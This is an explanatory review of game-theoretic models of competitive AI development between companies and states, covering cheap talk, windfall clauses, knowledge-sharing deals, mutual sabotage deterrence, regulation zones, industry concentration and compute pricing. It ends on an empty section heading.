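Cheap talk is communication that binds no one and doesn't directly affect anyone's payoffs. A treaty with no court to enforce it is cheap talk, as are most statements by governments and companies about their plans. Cheap talk seems unlikely to help, because every country, even one that intends to build, wants its rival to refrain and so has a reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the obvious arrangement, in which reluctant countries call themselves doves and aggressive ones call themselves hawks, still ends with everyone building.

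A less obvious arrangement works, in which the countries with the lowest costs ("very tough") and the highest costs ("normal") both say they are doves, while those in between ("fairly tough") say they are hawks. If both countries say they are hawks, neither builds. If only one does, both build. If both say they are doves, normal countries refrain and very tough ones build.

No country gains by switching messages. A very tough country will probably build anyway and wants an unarmed rival, which is most likely if it poses as a dove. A normal country would end up in more arms races if it called itself a hawk. A fairly tough country doesn't mind an arms race much but would hate to be caught unarmed, so it sends the hawkish message, which guarantees that both sides do the same thing.

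The messages break the chain of fear by removing the fairly tough countries from the pool of doves. In the first example, a self-declared dove is very tough with probability 23%, so refraining costs a normal country about 2.3 on average. Building costs it at least 2.6, even after allowing for the bonus it gets if the rival turns out to be unarmed. Solving Baliga and Sjöström's equations for three values of b, with costs again spread evenly from 0 to 8, gives these results:

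| Committed armers | Both refrain, without talk | Both refrain, with talk | Only one builds, with talk | Both build, with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 44% | 24% | 32% |
| 0.25% | 0% | 79% | 15% | 6% |
| 0.0125% | 0% | 95% | 4% | 1% |

Talk therefore works very well when committed armers are very rare, but only moderately well when they make up 5% of the population. Some normal countries still trust a very tough one and end up unarmed against it. Baliga and Sjöström show that no form of cheap talk can prevent this, because a country determined to build will never admit it. Talk can also fail completely, because there is always an equilibrium in which both sides ignore it.

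They find each kind of message in history. Britain was sincerely dovish in 1912, when Churchill proposed to Germany a "naval holiday" for the following year. Germany took a hawkish line, and the race in battleships went on. In 1935, Hitler signed an accord limiting his fleet to 35% of Britain's, with no intention of respecting it. The test ban that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1963 may have been sincere on both sides. The heads of AI companies who called for a joint slowdown in September 2026 also sent a dovish message. That message alone can't show which of them would slow down, but if most of them are of the normal kind, hearing it from one another could be enough for them to do so.

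In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, talk changes nothing, because a player's best move is the same whatever it expects the other to do. In the original weapons game, Country 1 would build even if it believed Country 2's promise to refrain. Baliga and Sjöström point out that this limits their own result. If striking first brings a large advantage, the game is probably a prisoner's dilemma, and players have to rely on deterrence. Anyone who dismisses talks between AI rivals as pointless is therefore assuming that each would race even if it were sure the other had stopped.

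### Promising to share the prize

When talk isn't enough, the players can try to change what they are competing for. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies promise to donate a large share of any enormous future profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams give up safety to win.

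Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away. The effect depends on how the firms feel about the causes that receive it. Bova and colleagues measure this by donation enmity, z, which works like enmity between rivals. At z = 0, a firm values the donation as much as keeping the money, and at z = 1, it regards the donation as no better than a disaster. The clause has two effects:

- the prize is worth 1 − τz to the winner, instead of 1
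- enmity falls from e to e(1 − τ)/(1 − τz)

Enmity falls because winner and loser now both see part of the prize go to the same causes, and they compete only for the rest. With two firms whose capabilities are public, a maximum capability (µ) of 2, e = 0.5 and z = 0.3, the model gives:

| Share pledged | Effective enmity | Risk of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 23% | 0.58 |
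| Half | 0.29 | 14% | 0.62 |
| All | 0 | 0% | 0.70 |

As long as z is below about 0.4, the firms do best by pledging everything, because the extra safety is worth more to them than the money. If z were 0.5, the expected payoff would fall to 0.53 with half the prize pledged and to 0.50 with all of it, and the firms would refuse to sign. The choice of causes therefore affects safety as well as fairness.

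More dangerous races make the clause more attractive. With five firms instead of two, each expects only 0.33 without a clause, and would accept a full pledge for any z up to 0.67. This limit is higher than its enmity towards its rivals, so it might sign even if it would rather see a rival keep the money than see it go to the chosen causes. Bova and colleagues warn policymakers against making a race more dangerous to encourage firms to sign, because the negotiations might fail.

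A firm that stayed out could benefit from the safer race without giving anything up. To prevent this, Bova and colleagues have the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. One refusal then cancels the deal for everyone, so each firm compares everyone joining with nobody joining.

Making the firms keep the promise is harder. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. A leader in a close race gains from a clause. For example, a leader with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.4 without a clause. Pledging 68% of the prize would bring complete safety and double its payoff from 0.40 to 0.80.

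But many leaders aren't in a close race. In the two-firm example, a full pledge gives each firm 0.70. A leader whose lead is above 0.35 can expect more than that without a clause, because it is already far enough ahead to be careful. With capabilities drawn at random, the lead is that large 68% of the time. Such a leader might accept a smaller pledge, which Bova and colleagues measure by comparing early and late clauses, but it would prefer no clause to the full pledge it signed. An early promise therefore needs outside enforcement, but Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm that won might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

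The model also assumes that the winner can divide the prize and hand over a share. This assumption fits profits better than it fits military dominance or the chance to shape the future by one's own values.

### Paying a laggard in knowledge

A leader might instead pay its rival to stay out of the race. In the preliminary draft *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) argue that such payments tend to fail when nobody can enforce the contract, but that sharing knowledge can succeed. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power.

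Paying a laggard in instalments to stop racing fails because the leader eventually has no reason to keep paying. Suppose the laggard is three steps behind, close enough to be dangerous if it races. If it accepts money and stops, the leader moves four steps ahead, then five, until the laggard could no longer catch up and the payments end. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal at the start. If the leader instead makes a single large payment, the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

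If the leader shares its discoveries in return for the laggard leaving the race, the laggard keeps advancing too. The laggard could then rejoin the race if the leader stopped sharing, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. The two sides also avoid duplicating each other's discoveries, and the laggard receives technology that the leader has already tested.

Stafford and Trager's model has two states whose stocks of knowledge grow by chance from round to round. Each new technology may harm both states, and there is a large reward for being first to reach transformative AI. They find that the possibility of a deal depends on the gap between the two:

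- If small advances bring little benefit, the leader can persuade a laggard to stay out as long as the laggard is far enough behind.
- If small advances are more valuable and there is a lot at stake in coming first, the laggard must be close enough to force the leader to bargain.

When the rewards are high, a sharing deal may hold only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is almost level would rather try to win, and one that is far behind has nothing to threaten the leader with. Some sharing deals hold even when the two states can't fully observe each other's compliance.

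Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a leader who reveals its strength should also offer the laggard transfers or shared technology. Shared technology is the more credible offer, because only it preserves the laggard's threat. But sharing could also spread dangerous technology, as critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty worry civilian nuclear help has done. Stafford and Trager reply that only nine of the roughly 40 countries able to build nuclear weapons have done so, though they add that allies' nuclear protection also helped keep the number low. AI may be harder to divide into safe and dangerous parts than nuclear technology, since the same methods can improve a medical system and a weapon. The states would also have to agree on how much knowledge is a fair exchange. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular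 milestones on a schedule.

A laggard may also refuse any deal that keeps it behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He recommends that the United States be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal in which it gives up throttling in exchange for pacing. Unlike Stafford and Trager's bargain, which makes accepting more attractive, the threat makes refusing worse for China. It works only if China believes that the United States would carry out the threat after a refusal and drop it after an agreement.

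### Oversight at home and promises abroad

Even two governments that want an agreement may be unable to prove that they are keeping it. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models this problem in two stages. Each state first chooses how closely to oversee its own AI industry, beyond what its domestic policy requires. Then, in each round until somebody develops AGI, each state can comply, race openly or cheat in secret.

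The model treats domestic oversight as a move in the international game. A government that doesn't know what its own companies are doing can't show a rival that they are complying. Unlike cheap talk, oversight is a burden, and a state that plans to cheat has more to lose from it. Whether restraint is possible depends on the state that finds transparency more burdensome, so its rival might gain by helping to pay for monitoring. But if each side doubts that the other will open up, both may stay secretive even though neither wants that.

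The RAND researchers also separate two reasons for cheating. A state that expects to suffer from the danger it creates partly deters itself. A state that cheats only to reach AGI first must be deterred by fear of detection, and, as in the model by Abraham and colleagues, the threat of punishment weakens as AGI gets closer. By then, only measures that make a state's position after AGI depend on how it behaved beforehand may still work. The windfall clause is one such measure, because it settles in advance how the prize will be divided. The RAND researchers recommend developing these measures early, while the threat of punishment can still support them.

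### When rivals can sabotage each other

Sabotage lets a player slow its rival without slowing itself. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models sabotage between the United States and China in a series of games, starting with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

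Root then adds "wonder weapons", destabilising weapons that an AGI breakthrough might bring. The made-up numbers below illustrate how they can raise the stakes. In the first column, sabotage brings only an economic advantage. In the second, a country that sabotages alone also gets a weapon worth 3 to it and −3 to its rival. If neither or both sabotage, each is equally likely to get the weapon, so its expected value is zero. The third column adds a shared harm, discussed below.

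| Payoff to a country | Economic rivalry | With a breakthrough weapon | With a shared harm of 5 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotages alone | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Neither sabotages | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Both sabotage | 2 | 2 | −3 |
| Is sabotaged and does not respond | 1 | −2 | −7 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

The weapon does not change the equilibrium, but it raises the gain from attacking a peaceful rival from 1 to 4. It also raises the loss from failing to respond to an attack by the same amount.

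Root then lets the game repeat and finds that repetition also adds to the instability. In earlier models, repetition could support cooperation because a cheated player could retaliate, but sabotage may take away that ability. In the second column, suppose each round counts 90% as much as the one before. Lasting restraint is worth 40. A country that attacks once and then faces sabotage in every later round gets only 26, so the threat of retaliation deters it. But if the first attack permanently cripples the rival, the attack is worth 80, so attacking becomes worthwhile once the chance of this is above about 26%.

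The next game in Root's series allows pre-emptive strikes, which make matters worse again. A country that fears a crippling blow has a reason to strike first, even if it would prefer that nobody struck. Baliga and Sjöström cite the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of 1914, in which each continental power believed that striking first would bring a major military advantage, so even a country that preferred peace was under great pressure to attack.

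The last extension works in the other direction. Root adds existential and systemic risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment (AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) and the spread of dangerous systems. These risks could create conditions for cooperation on non-proliferation. In the third column of the table, each country loses 5 if either chooses sabotage, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A country should still hold back only if it is at least 80% confident that its rival will too, which is a demanding condition. But talk could now be useful, when it could achieve nothing in the first two columns.

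The third column assumes that hostility makes a disaster more likely, for example because states under attack hide their projects and skip tests. But sabotage can also delay dangerous AI. If the delay reduced the risk more than the hostility raised it, the shared harm would be a reason to attack a reckless rival, and adding existential risk to the model would no longer favour peace.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

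In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) turn the delaying effect into a strategy they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals respond with preventive sabotage, which could mean secretly degrading its training runs or physically damaging its data centres. States expect this response, so none of them makes such a bid.

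A small game shows what this requires. One state decides whether to bid for dominance, and its rival then decides whether to sabotage the project. Without a bid, both get 0. A successful bid gives the first state 1 and its rival −1. Sabotage sometimes stops the bid, leaving both with 0 from the project, but the resulting conflict lowers both states' payoffs whether or not the sabotage works.

| Chance that sabotage works | Cost of conflict to each | Does the rival sabotage? | Does the first state bid? | Outcome |
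|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.3 | Yes (−0.5 against −1) | No (−0.1 against 0) | Deterrence |
| 80% | 0.1 | Yes (−0.3 against −1) | Yes (0.1 against 0) | Bid and sabotage |
| 40% | 0.3 | Yes (−0.9 against −1) | Yes (0.3 against 0) | Bid and sabotage |
| 40% | 0.5 | No (−1.1 against −1) | Yes (1 against 0) | Unopposed bid |

In the first row, the equilibrium is subgame-perfect because the rival would carry out its threat if the first state made a bid. The threat deters the bid, so the rival never has to act. The other rows show two ways deterrence can fail. If conflict would be too damaging, the rival won't act. If sabotage does little damage or is unreliable, the rival will act but the first state bids anyway, which leads to the conflict the threat was meant to prevent. Covert operations make the threat more believable by making conflict less damaging, but they may deter less for the same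 reason. A failed bid would also waste the money spent on it. The table leaves out this loss, which would make deterrence somewhat easier.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assesses the proposal in a piece for RAND. A later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, calls the proposal useful and thought-provoking but argues that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could strike the other's AI effort hard enough without nuclear weapons. In the small game, that means either a low chance of success or a cost of conflict so high that the rival would never act. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites two more critiques: a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on the risks of preventive attack, and an essay by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney whose title says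 that mutual sabotage "probably won't work".

Tan identifies a different problem with the nuclear comparison. Nuclear deterrence depends on a country being able to destroy its attacker in a second strike. This makes waiting safe, and the worse a nuclear war would be, the less tempting it is to strike first. In his model of an AGI race, the winner dominates its rivals in every field, so the losers cannot strike back, and the prospect of a worse disaster does not deter anyone from racing.

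MAIM avoids part of this problem because the punishment comes before the winner has finished. But the rival must then recognise a bid for dominance in time and distinguish it from ordinary research, which brings back the difficulties of finding hidden facilities and detecting activity quickly. If the rival acts too late, it cannot stop the bid, and if it acts on a false alarm, it starts a needless conflict. A state that knows its rival is watching has a reason to hide or disperse its projects, which makes both mistakes more likely.

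The severity of defeat also matters more here than in the earlier pause model, where it didn't affect whether a mutual pause was stable. Suppose the rival's payoff from losing is −5 instead of −1 in the last row of the table. The rival would then sabotage the project rather than leave the bid unopposed, since −3.5 is better than −5. The first state would still bid because it expects to gain 0.1, so the rival's greater fear of losing would lead to conflict without deterring the bid.

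*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a race would also worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. *Against racing to AGI* allows for deterrence only if it is carefully designed, and says that cooperation need not raise the chance of military escalation. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game for exploring when competitors might resort to cyberattacks or military force, and how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect this.

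*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States rely less on stopping a rival and more on making its own AI industry resilient and preparing defences against new AI-enabled weapons, whatever course AI development takes. If such defences made losing half as bad, the rival in the third row of the table would no longer find sabotage worthwhile. The bid would go ahead, but it would do less harm and there would be no conflict. However, resilience also makes sabotage less likely to succeed. In the first row, lowering sabotage's chance of success from 80% to 60% would give the first state an expected gain of 0.1 from bidding, so it would no longer be deterred. The rival would still respond with sabotage, so a measure meant to protect a country's data centres would have led to conflict.

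## Regulators, markets and more than two players

Two states that sabotage each other have no authority above them, but a government can inspect AI companies, fine them or pay them to be careful. Companies also earn money during the race, often face several rivals at once, and can copy what has worked for others. Models that include these features lead to different conclusions about when a race needs outside intervention.

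### Safe and unsafe developers

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model developers competing for "AI supremacy" in some field. Reaching it takes W rounds of work, and whoever gets there first wins a prize B. In each round a developer plays SAFE or UNSAFE. Playing SAFE costs c and brings one round's worth of progress. Playing UNSAFE costs nothing and is s times as fast, so a developer that always does it finishes in W/s rounds. Meanwhile, the two developers share a market income b in proportion to their speed. A single round pays a developer:

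| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **Plays SAFE** | b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| **Plays UNSAFE** | sb/(s + 1) | b/2 |

With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, which are among the values the researchers use, two safe developers get 1 each and two unsafe ones get 2 each. A safe developer facing an unsafe one gets 0.6, and its rival gets 2.4.

The model calculates the risk of a setback over the whole race. A developer that always plays UNSAFE has a probability p of a setback that wipes out all its gains, and one that plays UNSAFE half the time has half that risk. The model may also include a monitor that catches unsafe developers with some probability in each round and cancels their income for that round.

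Suppose nobody monitors, W is 100 and B is 10,000. Two safe developers share the prize, which is worth 50 a round to each, and their market income brings the total to 51. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize in about 67 rounds, which is worth 150 a round, plus 2.4 from the market. If p is 60%, it keeps this only 40% of the time, so it expects 61.0. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

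| Average payoff per round | p = 20% | p = 60% | p = 70% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 121.9 | 61.0 | 45.7 | 15.2 |
| Both safe | 51 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Both unsafe | 61.6 | 30.8 | 23.1 | 7.7 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Game | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |
| Imitation favours | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |

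The last row comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies how simple strategies spread through a population whose players tend to copy others who earn more. Ordinary game theory instead studies which choice is best for a player. Han and colleagues simulate 100 developers who meet in pairs, compare results and occasionally try a strategy at random. With their usual settings, a developer that sees another earning 10 more has a 73% chance of copying it.

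### Where regulation helps

When the prize is much larger than the market income, two thresholds for p divide the possible races into three zones. Developers as a group do better if they are all safe when p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% here. But safety spreads by imitation only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), which is 78%. The 3 comes from comparing the two strategies in a population that is half safe and half unsafe. Counting only the prize, a safe developer gets 50 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer that avoids a setback gets 150 and 75, which in total is 4.5 times as much, or 3s times.

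- **Below 33%**, unsafe development spreads, and the developers are better off for it. Rules that slow it would block beneficial speed.
- **From 33% to 78%**, unsafe development spreads although all would gain from safety. Regulation helps here.
- **Above 78%**, developers become safe without being told to, so regulation is unnecessary.

Han and colleagues call these the innovation, dilemma and compliance zones. The zones hardly change if the setback also hurts the safe rival, because a developer that has lost the prize has little else to lose.

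The dilemma zone grows with the number of developers. With N developers, safety spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N. For five developers, this threshold is 94%, while the lower threshold stays at 33%. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, and one is enough to take the prize from the rest. Adding teams usually had a similar effect in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues.

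The innovation zone depends on what counts as a benefit. Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to the public. If each setback harms outsiders nine times as much as it harms the developer, then with s = 1.5, safety is better for society whenever p is above 3.3%. Most of the innovation zone then becomes part of the dilemma zone. The model therefore supports light regulation of products whose failures hurt mainly their makers, but not of a technology that might ruin everyone.

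### Long races

The results change if supremacy is a million rounds away, because the prize is then worth almost nothing per round and developers' choices depend on market income. Two safe developers still get about 1 each, while two unsafe ones get 2(1 − p) each. Without monitoring, they therefore do better if both are unsafe when p is below 50%.

In a long race, retaliation also works. Han and colleagues include a conditional developer, which starts out safe and then copies its rival's previous move. This doesn't help in the short race, because the unsafe rival gets slightly ahead in the first round and stays ahead. In the long race, the conditional developer loses only one round's income and can compete with an unsafe rival once p is above 25%. When p is between 25% and 50%, safety may therefore spread even though the developers would earn more if they all took risks. Han and colleagues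 conclude that policy should encourage speed in such cases, and that less monitoring can raise welfare.

That advice is doubtful. In the model, catching an unsafe developer removes its product from the market for a round, which lowers welfare but does not spare any user from harm. A recall of a dangerous product would therefore count as a pure loss, and monitoring can help only by changing what developers do next.

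### Do developers copy or calculate?

Models in which players imitate successful competitors describe start-ups reasonably well, but they fit the race to AGI less well. Only a few companies are at the frontier, their leaders can anticipate what rivals will do, and there are no earlier races to AGI to learn from. If a strategy leads to disaster, there might also be nobody left to learn from the mistake.

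The modellers answer, in part, that their thresholds do not depend on the details of copying. Han and colleagues allow for mistakes and experiments, and their condition for which strategy spreads, called risk dominance, holds however strongly developers respond to success, at least in large populations. The same condition also identifies the better strategy for a deliberate player who thinks a rival is equally likely to choose either one.

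If two players choose deliberately instead of imitating others, the payoffs in the table above create a prisoner's dilemma for p between about 33% and 67%, and a stag hunt above that. In the part of the dilemma zone from 67% to 78%, a credible agreement could therefore be enough to make both players safe, whereas a population of imitators would drift into unsafe behaviour. At 90%, imitators become safe, but two deliberate players who each expect the other to be unsafe can remain unsafe, because their payoff is then 7.7 rather than 0.6. The claim that regulation is unnecessary in the compliance zone therefore depends on the evolutionary assumption. Experiments in which people play such games are a more direct way to find out which description is better.

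### Sanctions, rewards and pledges

Safe developers may be able to change the race themselves. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds developers that punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down, for example by reporting them to the authorities or refusing to share research. Other developers reward safe rivals by speeding them up, perhaps by lending them staff. Punishing or rewarding a rival also slows the developer that does it.

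The risk above which a safe strategy wins out against an unsafe one, again with s = 1.5, shows how much each incentive can do:

| | Lowest risk at which safety is favoured |
|---|---|
| No incentives | 78% |
| Punishment that slows both sides by 1.125 | 56% |
| Punishment that slows both sides by 1.5 or more | 33% |
| Reward that adds 3 to the rival's speed and costs 1.5 | 44% |

A punishment of 1.5 completely stops both the unsafe developer and the punisher, and nobody wins the prize, but the threat of it removes the whole dilemma zone. In ordinary social dilemmas, punishment promotes cooperation only if it hurts the offender much more than the punisher. Here it can work even when it badly hurts the punisher, because so much depends on speed.

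Rewards have a free-rider problem. A safe developer that accepts help without giving any always does better than one that gives it, so rewarding developers remain rare. They can still start a cycle in which they replace unsafe developers and are then replaced by safe developers that give no help.

Punishment, by contrast, can work too well. If it is strong and takes little from the punisher, it suppresses unsafe development even when the risk is low, which the researchers call over-regulation. Rewards do not have this effect, so Han and colleagues recommend them when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and sanctions when the risk is clearly high. But this recommendation again counts only the developers' welfare. If the unknown risk includes a catastrophe for everyone else, a policy that slows development too much may be safer than one that slows it too little.

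A later paper by the same four researchers, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), lets developers choose whether to sign a binding promise to be safe. Only those who sign and then break the promise face sanctions. The researchers find that this gives good results in all three zones of a short race, and the payoffs above suggest why. At a risk of 60%, two developers get 51 each if both are safe and 30.8 if both are unsafe, so they have a reason to sign. At 20%, they would get more if both were unsafe, so they can decline to sign and remain free to be unsafe. The promise works because, unlike cheap talk, it carries sanctions for anyone who breaks it.

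### Competitors with unequal connections

In these models, any developer may race against any other. Real companies compete only in some markets, and a few have far more rivals and partners than the rest. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the same game on networks, where each developer races only against its neighbours.

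When developers are placed on a square grid with four or eight neighbours each, the results are almost the same as before. On scale-free networks, where a few developers have very many connections and most have few, unsafe behaviour becomes less common at nearly every level of risk, in both short and long races. The effect is stronger when a developer's neighbours are also connected to one another. Limiting who meets whom therefore changes very little unless some competitors have many more connections than others.

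Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could influence a whole industry by focusing on a few well-connected participants. This approach is more useful for the wider AI industry, which has thousands of firms, than for the few companies training the most capable models. Those companies all compete with each other, which is close to the original case in which every participant interacts with every other.

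### How many companies should there be?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives a reason to doubt, in the case of AGI, competition policy's usual assumption that more rivals are better for the public. Each firm in the model divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk of doom rises.

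They also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, AGI becomes so dangerous that the expected value of achieving it turns negative, but the firms race anyway. For example, suppose success is worth 1 and doom −4, and the risk of doom is 10% with a few firms and 25% with many. Achieving AGI is then worth 0.5 with a few firms and −0.25 with many. But a firm that drops out of the crowded race expects −1 if a rival finishes with the same 25% risk, so it does better to keep racing. Tan's suicide region rests on the same reasoning, and here the number of competitors determines whether firms enter it.

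The effect of extra resources also depends on the critical number of firms. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. They can also make it safer when there are few firms, because developers can then invest in both speed and safety, but they make it more dangerous when the number of firms is above the critical number. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the researchers teach, reports Dziuda's conclusion that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. The researchers also see merit in a public AGI project that puts safety first, since it could make private firms more cautious.

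It is less clear how much one careful company can achieve. According to UChicago Harris, competitors should slow down if one firm credibly commits to doing so. Gan (2026) quantifies this response in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* and finds it fairly weak. His model covers a takeoff, the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, but a lab that arrives late is less likely to win the commercial prize.

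Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. If one rule slows all N labs together, the reduction in the cumulative hazard only has to exceed the discount rate r, which he sets at 0.25% a month. For a lab deciding alone, it has to exceed

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The first term is N times larger than under a common rule because each lab counts only its own share of the harm. The second represents the fear of losing the prize. It depends on how much a month's lead matters (κ = 0.075) and on the prize's share of the industry's total value (π = 0.5 for three labs). With three labs the sum is about 8.3% a month, 33 times the figure for a common rule. The results are:

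| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If only one of three labs adopts the 0.06% level, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. Leading by example also gets harder with more labs. When all N labs start even and one slows a little, its rivals also slow only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each surviving lab keeps regardless. With two labs this is always true. With three the prize must be more than 3 times that amount, and with four more than 8 times. If it is smaller, the others speed up.

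These figures are illustrative. The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability. If the risk at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it only to 3.8%, and fear of losing the prize explains less of the gap. The table also assumes that the number of labs does not directly affect the danger. If each extra lab adds its own hazard, each lab may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

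His most surprising result is that, in his model, labs would choose the same slow pace as under the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would add to a danger that it fully shared. Publishing with a delay would bring back part of the race, and the findings would also reach foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out.

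### The price of computing power

A government that cannot set the speed of research might influence it by raising or lowering the price of computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines how such price changes would affect safety. In the paper's model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance makes a developer more likely to win the race, but may also make its system harder to keep safe.

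The parameter α measures how quickly safety improves with the computing power devoted to it, β does the same for performance, and θ measures how much each gain in performance reduces safety. When the developers are identical, a higher price makes the race safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

To see why, suppose that computing power gets cheaper and a developer doubles what it spends on both safety and performance. The odds that its system is safe change by a factor of 2 to the power α − θβ. With α and β both 0.5, the odds improve if θ is below 1 and worsen if it is above 1. For example, odds of 9 to 1 rise to about 10.7 to 1 at θ = 0.5 and fall to about 7.6 to 1 at θ = 1.5. A tax on computing power therefore helps if safety can't keep up with performance, and does harm if it can.

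Which case applies may depend on the type of accident. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which nobody would buy if they were fast but unsafe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that for many kinds of accident, safety is part of the quality of an AI company's product, so fierce competition should encourage companies to invest in it. The same companies neglect research on catastrophic risks that might not affect customers until it is too late, so a single price for computing power can't suit both kinds of risk.

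The government could also give one developer a discount. If the discount is large enough, the developer's competitors hardly matter and it can spend freely on safety, so the risk of disaster approaches zero. But a smaller discount can increase the risk, because it helps the developer improve performance without ending the competition. Policymakers who knew only that large discounts work might therefore make things worse by offering a moderate one.

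Helping the more careful developer is also not always best. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is usually better to subsidise a company that thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does. When their views differ only slightly, the subsidy can backfire because the less careful rival may cut corners to keep up. If the careful company's caution comes from seeing a disaster as worse than its rival does, subsidising the reckless rival is often safer, because that rival is then under less pressure and the careful company won't give up much safety to compete.

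Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the game numerically for many combinations of values, so the patterns are regularities that haven't been proved. The prize in their model also has a fixed size. If a developer valued powerful AI for its own sake, even without competitors, a large subsidy might not lead it to spend the savings on safety. Developers in the model also can't leave the race, although a high enough price might cause some of them to leave.

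### Who is "the United States"?

Models of a race between two countries give each country one set of payoffs. Tan's model, for example, describes the United States and China as choosing to spend as little as possible on safety. As evidence, Tan cites the closure of safety teams at major AI labs, but this shows only what some companies wanted. Their government might have preferred something else and lacked the laws, information or votes to bring it about.

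In the earlier pause model, the risk at which a mutual pause becomes stable depends on how the gain from winning compares with the loss from disaster. Different groups in one country could have very different values for both:

| Who decides | Gain from winning | Loss from disaster | Pause is stable above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors who count only the money they put in | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| A government that counts national losses | 1 | 9 | 10% |
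| Voters who receive little of the profit | 0.2 | 9 | 2% |

The numbers are made up, but they show that "the country" may be in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depending on who makes the decision. At a risk of 5%, only the voters would keep to a mutual pause. At 20%, the government would too, but the investors would still want to race. Agencies within the government may also disagree, because a defence ministry will probably take the blame for falling behind and a safety regulator for an accident.

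Treating a country as one player can also hide the possibility that its companies want more regulation than its government does. Company leaders have called for rules while investing billions in the race. UChicago Harris suggests they may do so because a rule binding everyone relieves a company of the pressure to sacrifice safety. Their behaviour looks hypocritical if a model treats each company as simply for or against racing.

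Two governments might agree to slow down and then find that several companies at home are still racing each other. A government worried about a foreign race may also see a rule that ends the domestic race as unilateral restraint, and Jensen and colleagues note that countries may regulate too little for this reason. Gan's common rule covers only domestic labs, so his 6% does not account for what a foreign competitor might do.

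### Which payoff does a law change?

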